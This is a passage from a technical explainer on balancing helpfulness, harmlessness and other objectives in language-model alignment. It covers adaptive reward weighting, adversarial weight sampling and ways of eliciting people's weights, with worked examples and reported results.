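where π_base is the frozen model and π_w is the reward model set to weights w. Suppose the frozen model would begin with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40%, and the reward model, set to favour harmlessness, gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the answer begins with "Sorry" about 86% of the time.

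The reward model learns from separate comparisons for each objective. Each training step draws nonnegative weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the objectives' losses. As in Panacea, the weights enter through a small matrix between the low-rank factors B and A, but this matrix can mix the directions as well as scale them.

The user supplies the weights, and the operator has to run a reward model alongside the language model for every token. But the reward model can be much smaller than the language model it steers. Lin and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters to steer a language model with 65 billion.

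In one of their examples, a user asked for help with insurance fraud. The system listed ways to commit it when all the weight was on helpfulness and advised against it when all the weight was on harmlessness. At equal weights, it recommended accurate claims with proper documents.

The system followed the weights as intended, which shows a problem with letting users set them. The woman outside her house mostly bears the consequences of her own choice, but fraud has a victim who had no say in the weights. A high weight on helpfulness does not always produce harmful instructions. When a user asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity, Gupta and colleagues' model advised against it even with an 80% weight on helpfulness. Still, a developer may want to limit the weights that users can choose on some prompts. Deciding which prompts requires the same judgement about context that a weight adapter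 tries to learn.

### Training on the weights the model serves worst

In most of these methods, the developer fixes the weight distribution before training. Lee and colleagues adjust it during training. Their method, MAESTRO, states the weights in a text prefix ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), followed by a short system message that describes each objective and instructs the model to prioritize those with higher weights. The user supplies the percentages, and the network needs no extra components to process them.

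J(w) is the average weighted score of the model's answers when both the prefix and the reward use weights w. Training usually aims to maximise the average of J(w) over a fixed distribution of weights. Lee and colleagues show how this can leave a minority of users worse off. Suppose 10% of draws of w fall in a difficult region of the simplex. One model scores 1.0 elsewhere and 0.8 in that region, while another scores 1.1 and 0.7. The second has the higher average, 1.06 against 0.98, although it serves users in the difficult region worse.

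MAESTRO aims for a good result under the least favourable distribution:

max over models, min over α, of E[J(w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

Here α is a list with one positive number per objective. Raising one objective's number shifts the draws towards that objective, and raising all the numbers together gathers the draws around a point. Lee and colleagues call the part of the algorithm that adjusts α the "adversary" because it lowers the average that the language model's training raises.

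Drawing w from a Dirichlet keeps the draws spread over a neighbourhood. If the adversary instead picked the single worst w, training would credit improvement only at that point, and the point could jump as the model changed. Each number in α is limited to between 0.001 and 100. With two objectives and both numbers at 100, the draws still have a standard deviation of about 0.035.

### How the adversary updates the distribution

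The adversary starts from an even spread, α = (1, 1) for two objectives. It takes a small batch of prompts, draws weights for each and has the current model answer. Each answer j then gets a payoff Rⱼ, a weighted measure of how well it did. For each objective i, the algorithm computes

gᵢ = average over the batch of (Rⱼ − b) · (log wⱼᵢ − E[log wᵢ]),

where wⱼᵢ is the weight on objective i for answer j and b is the batch's average payoff. The second bracket is positive when the draw gave objective i more weight than is typical under the current distribution, measured on the log scale. Then

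αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ).

The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. If answers with a high weight on harmlessness do badly, g for harmlessness is negative, its α goes up, and later draws tend to put more weight on harmlessness. Because the update is multiplicative, α can never become negative.

Here is one step with an invented batch of two answers. At α = (1, 1), E[log wᵢ] is −1 for both objectives.

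| Draw | Helpful, harmless weights | Rⱼ − b | Second bracket, helpful | Second bracket, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.777 | −0.609 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.609 | 0.777 |

The averages are g = 0.069 for helpfulness and −0.069 for harmlessness, so α moves to (0.993, 1.007). A single step barely changes the distribution, but many steps in the same direction add up. If the model did worst near equal weights, both components of α would rise and the draws would cluster there.

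The payoff uses approximate ranks because an objective with numerically larger scores would otherwise dominate the update. For each objective, the algorithm compares answer j with every other answer in the batch and averages σ(rⱼ − rⱼ′), the Bradley–Terry function of the gap between their scores. Each average lies between 0 and 1, and Rⱼ is the weighted sum of these averages over the objectives. Multiplying the gaps by a larger sharpness setting τ brings the averages closer to exact ranks, but Lee and colleagues leave τ at 1.

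Comparing the answers in a batch is noisy because they belong to different prompts. Reward models trained on comparisons have no common zero point across prompts, so a low reward may reflect the prompt rather than the weights. Since the algorithm draws weights independently of prompts, this noise should average out over many batches.

The ranks affect only the adversary. The language model still trains on the raw weighted sum, so the result of a user's choosing "50% harmless, 50% helpful" depends on the units of the two reward models.

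### Alternating with the language model

In each round, the model first answers eight prompts and the adversary updates α. The model then answers 64 more prompts with weights from the updated distribution and learns from the results. The adversary therefore adds one answer for every eight that train the model.

The learning step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. For every objective, PPO estimates how much better an answer scored than expected. MAESTRO adds up these estimates using the weights in the prefix. The next round starts with a slightly different model, which may perform poorly on different weights than before.

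Lee and colleagues prove that a model within some margin ε of the best possible score at every w is also within ε of the best worst case. The proof covers the max-min objective, not the algorithm used to optimize it. They acknowledge that the rank-based update is a heuristic and evaluate it by experiment. MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in their main comparison.

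The adversary identifies the weights "served worst" by their low scores, but a low score can come from too little training or from a conflict between the objectives that no training can remove. On the locked-door prompt, a perfect model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would score 0.9 when either objective had all the weight, but only 0.61 at the crossing point. The adversary would keep drawing weights near that point even though the model had nothing left to learn there. Telling the two causes apart would require the best achievable score at each w, and finding it could take the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

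The Dirichlet is also limited because it can have only one peak inside the simplex. If a model did badly at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 but well at 0.5, no setting of α would concentrate samples around both 0.2 and 0.8 while avoiding 0.5.

### Opposite answers to the same complaint

Preference Orchestrator avoids weights that seem unlikely for the prompt, while MAESTRO searches for weights at which the model scores badly, regardless of whether they suit the prompt.

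Liu and colleagues think that training on the bomb prompt at 20% harmless and 80% helpful wastes compute, because the combination is irrelevant. MAESTRO treats this combination like any other, and if answers at such weights score low, the adversary samples those weights more often for every kind of prompt. Which approach uses compute better depends partly on how many users will set their own weights, since training at unusual weights helps few people if almost everyone accepts a default.

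Lee and colleagues object that Preference Orchestrator's single prediction per prompt "covers no region of the simplex". If the weights are always a function of the prompt, they add no information beyond it. The model could do just as well in training without using the weights, and its responses could then stay the same when a user changed them.

The objection is weaker against the weight-conditioned version of Preference Orchestrator. Before the adapter is used, that model trains on existing answers and their measured scores. These scores can differ between answers to similar prompts, so the model has some chance to learn what the numbers mean apart from the prompt.

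A developer could also train the model across the simplex with MAESTRO and have an adapter supply default weights whenever the user leaves them out. MAESTRO needs something like this because it can't choose weights for a user who states none. The woman outside her house and the landlord would start from the same default, and either could change it if it served them badly.

The two parts may need adjustment to work together. In the invented examples, the adapter's targets for the door and the bomb are close to the corners of the simplex. Lee and colleagues report that their model scored much lower near the centre than at the corners, so their adversary concentrated on the centre. The combined system could therefore send many users to the weights on which the model had trained least.

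## The case for letting the optimiser set the weights

On a third view, the training algorithm should adjust the weights, because a model learns its objectives at different speeds while hand-set weights stay fixed. A weight adapter picks weights to suit a prompt and a user picks them to suit a request, but neither takes account of how training is going. Suppose a model already writes answers about as short as they can be but still gets a quarter of its maths problems wrong. With fixed weights, brevity keeps its original share of the reward, although the model has little left to gain from it.

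### Uneven learning

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* measured the difference in speed by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on maths problems with one objective at a time. Training for brevity alone stopped producing gains at about step 165, and training for clarity alone did so after step 240. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found a sharper difference in a small model learning to call software tools. Its reward for correct calls levelled off by about step 30, while its reward for correct formatting stayed near zero during that time and rose afterwards.

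A nearly mastered objective can also do harm, because the remaining differences between answers on it are mostly noise. He et al. give an example with four answers to one prompt. One answer has a real lead of 0.03 on an objective that the model is just beginning to learn, but noise of the same size on the mastered objective cancels it. That answer gets no credit, and one that scored well only by chance ranks first.

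### Rewarding a larger front

One of the two methods in *Learning to Optimize* is for developers who have already chosen objective weights. It uses hypervolume, the size of the region of reward space that a set of trade-offs dominates. The region needs a lower boundary, so someone has to choose a reference point that is no better than any of the trade-offs on any objective.

After each training step, the algorithm tests the model on validation problems and compares its average scores with the best trade-offs so far. If the new scores enlarge the hypervolume by ΔHV, the algorithm computes a multiplier

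m = 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

and multiplies the weighted reward of every answer in the next step by m.

The locked-door scores can illustrate this if they stand for whole models. With the reference point at (0, 0), C at (0.9, 0.2) and D at (0.4, 0.9) together dominate an area of 0.46. A new model with E's scores, (0.6, 0.5), adds 0.06, so m is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a model that adds nothing. Adding E increases the hypervolume even though no weighted sum ranks E first.

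The researchers call this "weight adaptation", but the multiplier does not change the balance the developer set between objectives. It only makes some updates stronger than others, much as changing the learning rate would. Even this effect should disappear with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels any factor that multiplies every reward in the group.

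The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Math500, a set of competition problems. The rewards came from simple rules rather than from reward models trained on human judgements. Accuracy meant matching the known solution, conciseness meant being short compared with earlier answers, and clarity meant containing words such as "first" and "second". The researchers tried three sets of weights with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms and averaged the scores of the non-dominated models from each run.

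The hypervolume method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, and half the weight on accuracy, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and cut average length from 837 to 827 tokens. With GRPO and the same weights, it raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and cut length from 701 to 619 tokens. If the runs used GRPO's standard division, the multiplier cannot explain the gain with GRPO, and chance differences between runs are a more likely cause.

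### Moving weight by gradients

The paper's other method needs no weights from anyone. It starts from the gradient gᵢ of each objective, the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises that objective fastest. At every step the algorithm computes

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)

and updates the weights by

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η · Iᵢ / μ),

then rescales them to sum to one. Here η is the learning rate, and a larger μ keeps the weights closer to their previous values.

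The rule comes from asking which weights would most improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives after one more step. A step with weights w moves the parameters by η(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ), which raises that sum by roughly η(w₁I₁ + … + wₙIₙ). Objectives with a high I should therefore get more weight. An objective has a high I if its gradient is large, which suggests that the model still has much to learn, or if its gradient points the same way as the others.

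Suppose that the gradients for accuracy and clarity are both (1, 0) and the gradient for brevity is (0, 1). The sum is (2, 1), so I is 2 for accuracy and clarity but 1 for brevity. If η/μ is 1, a single update changes equal weights to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Brevity gets less weight, even though its gradient is as long as the others, because no other gradient points in the same direction. Adding a second measure of brevity would make the weights equal again, though nobody's priorities would have changed.

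In the experiment on Math500, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The researchers suggest that a model quickly learns to be concise and then needs less training for it. They also found that training for accuracy and training for clarity changed the model in similar ways, so this formula would favour those two objectives anyway.

With REINFORCE, gradient-based weights gave 80.2% accuracy with answers averaging 1,202 tokens. The best of the three fixed settings reached 76.4%, and none averaged fewer than 1,336 tokens. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others, gradient-based weights gave shorter and clearer answers, but one fixed setting was a percentage point more accurate. Across the three algorithms, gradient-based weights reached their best trade-offs in about six fewer steps than fixed weights,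 out of roughly 70.

The GRPO result, which also looks good on its own, is less convincing when compared with the hypervolume experiment. Fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for conciseness and clarity gave quite different results in the two experiments. For the gradient experiment, the researchers changed the learning-rate schedule and effectively switched off clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model.

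| Qwen3-8B on Math500, GRPO | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, hypervolume experiment | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |
| Fixed weights, gradient experiment | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based weights | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

Fixed weights under the ordinary settings did almost exactly as well as the moving ones, so part of the reported gain may come from settings that suited fixed weights badly. In further tests, the researchers gave every method the same constant learning rate on algebra problems, on database queries that had to be both correct and safe from attack, and with three other model families. They again report better trade-offs with moving weights than with fixed ones, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gain to the settings.

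### Variation as a cheaper signal

Computing a separate gradient for each objective takes extra backward passes through the network, the calculations that work out how each parameter affects the reward. He and colleagues avoid them with Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), which uses only the scores in the current batch. For each objective k, it computes the coefficient of variation

CVₖ = (standard deviation of rₖ) / (mean of rₖ),

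with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The weight is the objective's share of the total:

wₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + … + CVₙ).

If all answers score about the same on an objective, comparing them teaches the model little about it. This is the reasoning for weighting each objective in proportion to its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of its rewards divided by their mean. For a reward that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, CV equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of answers that pass. An objective with a 90% pass rate has a CV of 0.33 and one with a 20% pass rate has a CV of 2, so their weights are 0.14 and 0.86.

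He and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to call tools and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. They combined SAW with GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that normalises the rewards separately before adding them.

| Overall accuracy, tool calling | Equal weights | Gradient-based | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
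| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW came first in every row, but its lead over equal weights ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. On summaries of Reddit posts, which a language model scored out of 20 for quality and conciseness together, SAW raised the GRPO result from 18.20 to 18.80, and the gradient-based method reached 18.76. Training time differed much more. With the 3-billion-parameter model and GRPO, a training step took 119 seconds with equal weights, 122 with SAW and 344 with the gradient-based method, so saving six steps in 70 would still leave the gradient-based method much slower overall.

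SAW suits rewards computed by fixed rules better than rewards learned from human comparisons. Its formula divides by the mean score, so an objective's weight depends on where zero falls on its scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. He et al. acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring scores from the lowest one in the batch. They tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

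### Correcting the step and keeping the weights

An optimiser can also respond to conflicts without changing the weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, train directly on comparisons, with a separate DPO loss for each objective. The user supplies objective weights, and the usual method follows the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀ = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ. Their method, RACO, adds a correction when the gradients conflict.

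Take weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and loss gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is (0.68, 0.16). A small step of size η against it lowers the first loss by 0.68η but raises the second by 0.28η, so the less important objective gets worse. RACO looks near g₀ for a direction that treats the worse-off objective better. It solves for a mixture p of the gradients and moves along

g₀ + c · ‖g₀‖ · (p₁g₁ + … + pₙgₙ) / ‖p₁g₁ + … + pₙgₙ‖,

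where c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. With c = 0.4, the step now lowers the first loss by 0.51η and leaves the second almost unchanged.

The correction can overshoot and favour an objective the user cares little about, so RACO caps each pₖ at the user's weight wₖ. If the solver returns 0.3 and 0.7 while the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the cap turns the mixture into 0.3 and 0.2, or 60% and 40% after rescaling. But the cap doesn't help in the example with the two gradients, where the solver puts the whole correction on the second objective. Capping it at 0.2 changes nothing there because the formula rescales the mixture anyway.

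Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the user-weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. The user's weights therefore still determine where training can stop, although the correction changes the path it takes. There can be many critical points, so a different path may lead to a better one.

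In Chen and colleagues' summarisation data, the higher-quality summary was the longer one in 60% of 92,858 comparisons. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at five weight settings, and RACO had the outermost Pareto front on both models. They also tested helpfulness against harmlessness on BeaverTails, using GPT-5.1 as a judge that put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO beat both rival methods on all four models, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At 0.2 it lost some comparisons, with a win rate as low as 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that in these cases RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

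### Adjusting weights while the answer is being written

Once a model is in service, a program can still shift weights within a single answer. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, do this without any training or reward models. The user describes each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and gives it a starting weight. For each token, the program compares the probability the model assigns with and without the description in the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio serves as a reward, and the program adds up these rewards over the answer so far. With R̂ₖ for the running total, the new weights are proportional to

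wₖ(start) · exp(−R̂ₖ / τ).

An objective that has fallen behind gains weight. The setting τ determines how far the weights can move from the user's. If the starting weights are 0.7 for expertise and 0.3 for accessibility, and the totals are 2 and 1, the new weights are 0.46 and 0.54 at τ = 1, the value Luo and colleagues use. At τ = 10 they would be 0.68 and 0.32.

At τ = 1, a lead of 0.85 for expertise makes the weights equal, however long the answer is. The user's preference for expertise can therefore count for less per token in a long answer than in a short one. MATO partly makes up for this by also stating the starting weights in a prompt that influences every token.

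Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of the four scores averaged 3.22, compared with 2.96 when the prompt just listed the preferences. Adjusting the weights accounts for only part of such gains. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, fixing the weights at their starting values lowered the average worst score from 1.87 to 1.80, and also removing a further optimisation step lowered it to 1.62. In a separate test with unequal weights on helpfulness and humour, MATO followed the weights better than other methods that need no training.

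Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, ask for no preference at all. Their method, RMOD, protects whichever objective is doing worst. In theory it solves

max over π, min over w, of λ · (w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)) − KL(π ‖ π₀),

where Vₖ(π) predicts the final score on objective k from the unfinished answer, and λ sets how much the scores count against drift from the original model π₀. In practice, the model writes 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. The program searches for the weights that make the prospects look worst, picks the continuation with the highest score under those weights, and repeats the process for the next block. MAESTRO's adversary also looks for bad weights, but it uses them to decide what to train on.

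At the exact solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected score, and any objective with zero weight has a score at least as high. On 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, Son and colleagues compared the worse of the two scores with that of the original model, Gemma-2-2b-it. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons. The same kind of decoding with equal weights won 57.6%, so searching for the worst weights added 1.5 percentage points.

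### When shorter answers cost accuracy

Most of these gains come when a model can still improve on several objectives at once. *Learning to Optimize* also reports on two models that could not, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their answers became less accurate as they got shorter, and neither of the paper's methods helped much. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already made the easy improvements or that the models lacked the capacity for more. They leave the question of which objective should take priority in such a conflict to future work.

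An optimiser can help to reach a chosen trade-off between accuracy and length, but neither the rewards nor more information about gradients can determine which trade-off to choose. Suppose one version of a model solves 80% of problems in 600 tokens and another solves 76% in 300. A company that answers millions of easy questions may want the shorter answers, while an engineer checking the load on a bridge wants the more accurate ones.

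Objective weights serve two purposes. The first is to steer training, as a learning rate does. If one set of weights leads to a model that is better on every objective, that set is better whatever the user's priorities, so an optimiser can set weights for this purpose. The second is to express which objectives matter more when choosing between models that are each better at something. Scores on the separate objectives cannot show that choice to be mistaken, so an optimiser has no basis for making it.

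SAW illustrates the danger of confusing tuning weights with judgements of importance. If 99% of answers pass a safety check and 50% pass a helpfulness check, the coefficients of variation are about 0.1 and 1, so safety gets 9% of the weight. This is reasonable for tuning, since few answers in the batch differ on safety. It would be alarming as a judgement of importance, because the 1% that fail may include the most damaging answers.

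He and colleagues allow for this with priority weights αₖ, which the developer chooses and the algorithm multiplies by its own weights. But the products can differ considerably from the stated priorities. If the developer assigns 0.9 to safety and 0.1 to helpfulness in this example, safety gets 47% of the total weight. Its share would rise again if the model began to fail the safety check more often.

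### Where the choice goes

Liu and colleagues complained that users have to choose weights. RACO, MATO and the hypervolume method do not solve this problem, because all three start with weights that someone has stated. The gradient-based method and RMOD do solve it, but other decisions then determine how the objectives are balanced.

| Method | What the algorithm adjusts | What people still choose |
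|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume-guided | Strength of each update | Objective weights, reference point |
| Gradient-based | Weights at each training step | Which objectives to include, and their units |
| SAW | Weights at each training step | Priority weights, zero point of each reward |
| RACO | Direction of each update | Objective weights, size of the correction |
| MATO | Weights at each token | Starting weights, how far they may move |
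| RMOD | Weights for each block of text | Scale for comparing objectives, strength λ |

Some of these settings look technical but affect the trade-off. In the hypervolume example, a new model at (1.0, 0.1) adds 0.01 to the area when the reference point is (0, 0). Lowering the harmlessness reference to −1 increases this to 0.11, so the reward for a very helpful and rather harmful model is stronger. In RACO, Chen and colleagues tried different sizes of correction for each model family and settled on values from 0.4 to 0.8. On summaries, a larger correction gave somewhat better quality but longer text.

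The gradient-based method replaces stated weights with the sum of all the scores, which weights the rewards equally in whatever units they have. In the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, doubling the brevity scores raises brevity's I from 1 to 4 while the other two stay at 2, so brevity gains weight instead of losing it.

RMOD replaces the weights with a rule that no objective may fall behind. To apply this rule, the program must compare helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and the comparison again depends on their units. Son and colleagues normalised the rewards in one experiment for this reason. RMOD's behaviour also depends on the setting λ. At low values it behaved much like decoding with equal weights, and at high values it concentrated on the worst-performing objective.

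Even if the scores are perfectly comparable, protecting the worst-served objective is a judgement about what people should get. A rule that picks the answer with the highest minimum score would choose E, the general account of how locks work, for the locked-door prompt, because E's lower score is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for D and 0.2 for C. If the answers to the bomb prompt had the same scores, the rule would choose a general account of how bombs work over a refusal. RMOD applies the rule to expected scores instead of single answers, but it also uses only the scores.

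## Can people state weights, and what can they state instead?

People need not use a number to say how much harmlessness they would give up for a more helpful answer. Liu et al. and Wang et al. both assert that users struggle to set numerical weights, but neither cites a user study. In the tests of Self-Guided Alignment, reward models and GPT-4o scored the answers, and no user tried to set anything.

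One of those tests gives a rough idea of how much the choice of scores matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted scores with full marks on every objective, which a user in a hurry might enter. Across three datasets and two models, this lowered the win rate against reference answers in every case, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. The two largest drops were on HelpSteer2, which has five objectives. On HH-RLHF, which has two, the drop was at most 0.4 points. These win rates count every objective equally, so they don't measure whether users would have got the balance they wanted.

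### How people judge importance

Decision analysis, the study of structured choices such as which job to take or where to build a power station, has used weighted sums for decades. Martin Weber and Katrin Borcherding reviewed experiments on how people set these weights in *Behavioral Influences on Weight Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1993). Two of the distortions they discuss could also affect someone setting weights for a chatbot.

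The weights people state respond too little to the range of outcomes. Suppose a company is choosing between several models and scales each objective so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the candidates' rates of harmful answers differ by one percentage point, the company might reasonably weight harmlessness and helpfulness equally. If the rates differ by 20 points, and each point matters as much as before, harmlessness should get 20 times the weight of helpfulness, or about 95% of the total. People tend to adjust far less. Someone who believes the two objectives are about equally important may give them similar weights whatever the candidates are.

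The other distortion is that users give an objective more weight when it is split into parts. If a settings menu replaces "harmlessness" with "no dangerous instructions" and "no insults", users tend to give the two parts together more weight than they gave the single item. A developer could shift users' stated priorities this way without meaning to.

If a language model chooses the weights, they may also depend on how the objectives are divided. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, asked GPT-6.1-sol to compare pairs of answers on five criteria without telling it how much each criterion counted. When each answer was better on one criterion and the rest were tied, the model picked a winner in only 8 of 148 cases. When one answer was better on two criteria and the other on one, it picked a winner in 103 of 156 cases, always the answer that was better on two. A judge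 that counts criteria in this way would probably give an objective more influence if somebody split it in two.

Swing weighting tries to correct for the objectives' ranges by including them in the question. A person imagines an option at the worst level of every objective and picks the objective they would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. If the swing in harmlessness gets 100 points and the swing in helpfulness gets 60, dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375.

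A chatbot user setting a "harmlessness" slider has no such range to consider. The slider looks the same for a question about sunburn, where the worst available answer may only be vague, as it does for a question about bombs, where the worst answer could get people killed.

Some public bodies also ask which attribute matters more without giving the range. For a new system of allocating donor organs in the United States, the national transplant network showed participants pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and asked which was more important if all else was equal, without specifying how many miles were at stake. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to such questions for a different reason. They argue that people should be asked what results they want from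 the system as a whole, rather than how to choose between patients.

### What "70% helpful" means

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the scores, so even a person with perfectly consistent priorities cannot tell what "70% helpful, 30% harmless" will do. In the table below, a user applies those weights to the two answers to the locked-door prompt, and only the scale of the harmlessness scores changes between rows.

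| Harmlessness scores | Total for C (instructions) | Total for D (locksmith) | Winner | Equivalent request on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.66 | 0.42 | C | 82% helpful |
| Original | 0.69 | 0.55 | C | 70% helpful |
| Doubled | 0.75 | 0.82 | D | 54% helpful |

Multiplying the harmlessness scores by c has the same effect on the trade-off as changing the weight on helpfulness from w to

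w / (w + c(1 − w)).

With c = 2, a stated weight of 0.7 acts like 0.54, which is below the crossing point of 0.58. To restore the old balance, the user would have to state a helpfulness weight of 0.82, which she could work out only if she knew about the change.

Doubling the r₂ scores also weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward. In the original units, the weighted sum becomes 0.7r₁ + 0.6r₂, which is 1.3 times a sum with weights of 0.54 and 0.46. Training with the same penalty coefficient β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

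This can happen without anyone doubling the scores on purpose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model gets its scale from how consistently people choose, so the scale measures agreement, not importance. If nearly everyone agrees that one answer is slightly ruder than another, the gap in scores could be larger than the gap for a dangerous error that only experts notice.

Developers can divide each reward by its standard deviation over some set of answers. The weights then no longer depend on the reward model's raw units, but they depend on the set. If the set contains few answers to dangerous prompts, the harmlessness scores vary little, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

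Rescaling does not help a user who disagrees with the reward model about what is helpful. Pan and colleagues measured how much such disagreements can matter, using people in place of reward models. In their dataset, MultiPref, four people compare each pair of language-model answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also says which is better overall. They applied a rule that needs no weights, under which an answer wins if it dominates the other.

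They applied the rule first to each person's own judgements on the three objectives, and then to the average judgements of the other three people. In 2,707 cases, both versions picked a winner and the person had a clear overall preference. The rule contradicted that preference in 0.6% of these cases when it used the person's own judgements and in 28.8% when it used other people's. The gap was similar when the rule used one other person's judgements instead of the average of three. Better weights could not have closed the gap, since the rule doesn't use any. For stated weights to work in a chatbot, users must also judge each objective roughly as its reward model does.

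### Choosing between two options

Instead of asking people for weights, a program can infer them from choices between two options. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, compare two explanations of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6. The first uses eight filled cells and one rule, and the second uses four filled cells and three rules. The researchers consider the first easier to understand. But if cells and rules have equal weight and a lower total is better, the first totals 9 and the second 7, so the weighted sum selects the harder explanation. It selects the easier one only if rules have more than twice the weight of cells.

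Foschini and colleagues learn such weights from choices. After each choice, the algorithm updates the weights by

w ← w + η · (features of the rejected option − features of the chosen option),

where η is the learning rate and the features here are the numbers of cells and rules. If the weights start at 1 and 1 and η is 0.15, choosing the first explanation changes them to 0.4 for cells and 1.3 for rules. The first explanation now has a total of 4.5 and the second 5.5, so the weights agree with the choice.

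The scale problem affects this method too. The two explanations differ by four cells but only two rules, so the update changes the weight on cells twice as much as the weight on rules. Foschini and colleagues rescale the features during learning to keep large numbers from dominating, so the developer still has to deal with the units even though the user no longer has to understand them.

The choice of question also matters. Asking whether someone prefers A or B for sunburn reveals nothing about their weights, because A dominates B. Foschini and colleagues noticed that an existing method often asked such questions. They required the second option to be better than the first on at least one objective, and favoured questions about objectives that seemed important or that earlier questions had rarely tested. Their changes led to better explanations than the existing method, both with simulated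 users and in a test with real people on Sudokus.

A good question can rule out many weights. Someone who prefers C to D for the locked door must give helpfulness a weight above 0.58, which eliminates 58% of the possible weights. A new pair of answers with a crossing point at 0.79 would halve the remaining range. After five such halvings, the weight would lie in an interval about 0.01 wide, if the person always chose by the same weighted sum. More objectives require more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that when preferences need not follow a weighted sum, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

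Researchers used comparisons to find out how people think the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each question showed two possible results of an allocation system, measured on six objectives, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. The screen gave the differences in ordinary units, for example 692 fewer deaths a year in exchange for 95 fewer transplants. Participants could choose either result or answer that the two were too close to call.

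The algorithm tracks the region of weights consistent with the answers so far and asks questions that cut through the middle of it. If 30 questions are not enough, it switches to a second procedure that is certain to converge when the answers are consistent. The 26 people who finished, all from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. Those who gave up did so after about eight questions on average, and the researchers left them out of the results.

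Each remaining participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding questions that participants found too close to call. Many of the wrong predictions involved options that the weights rated almost equally. Accuracy on all the test questions rose to 91.2% when the researchers counted wrong predictions as correct if the two options' totals differed by no more than 0.1.

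Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the participants' earlier answers, and asked the models to predict the test answers. The best accuracy was 73.1% without the learned weights and 79.2% with them. The weights alone predicted 82.3%. The last two figures differ by only four of the 130 test answers, so the comparison does not establish that the weights alone are better than a language model that has access to them. The results do suggest that the explanations added little to what the choices had already revealed.

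People gave years of life gained an average weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list an average of 0.28. Their weights differed considerably, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.20. Because the researchers scaled every objective from 0 to 1, each weight refers to the full range of that objective, as in swing weighting.

Answering forty questions may be reasonable when setting a policy for who gets a donor heart, but few people would do it before asking a chatbot about a locked door. They would need to do it only once, though, if their weights stayed the same across prompts. The study had no group that entered weights directly, so it does not measure how much comparisons improve on that method, which Liu and colleagues criticize.

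### Fewer comparisons for language models

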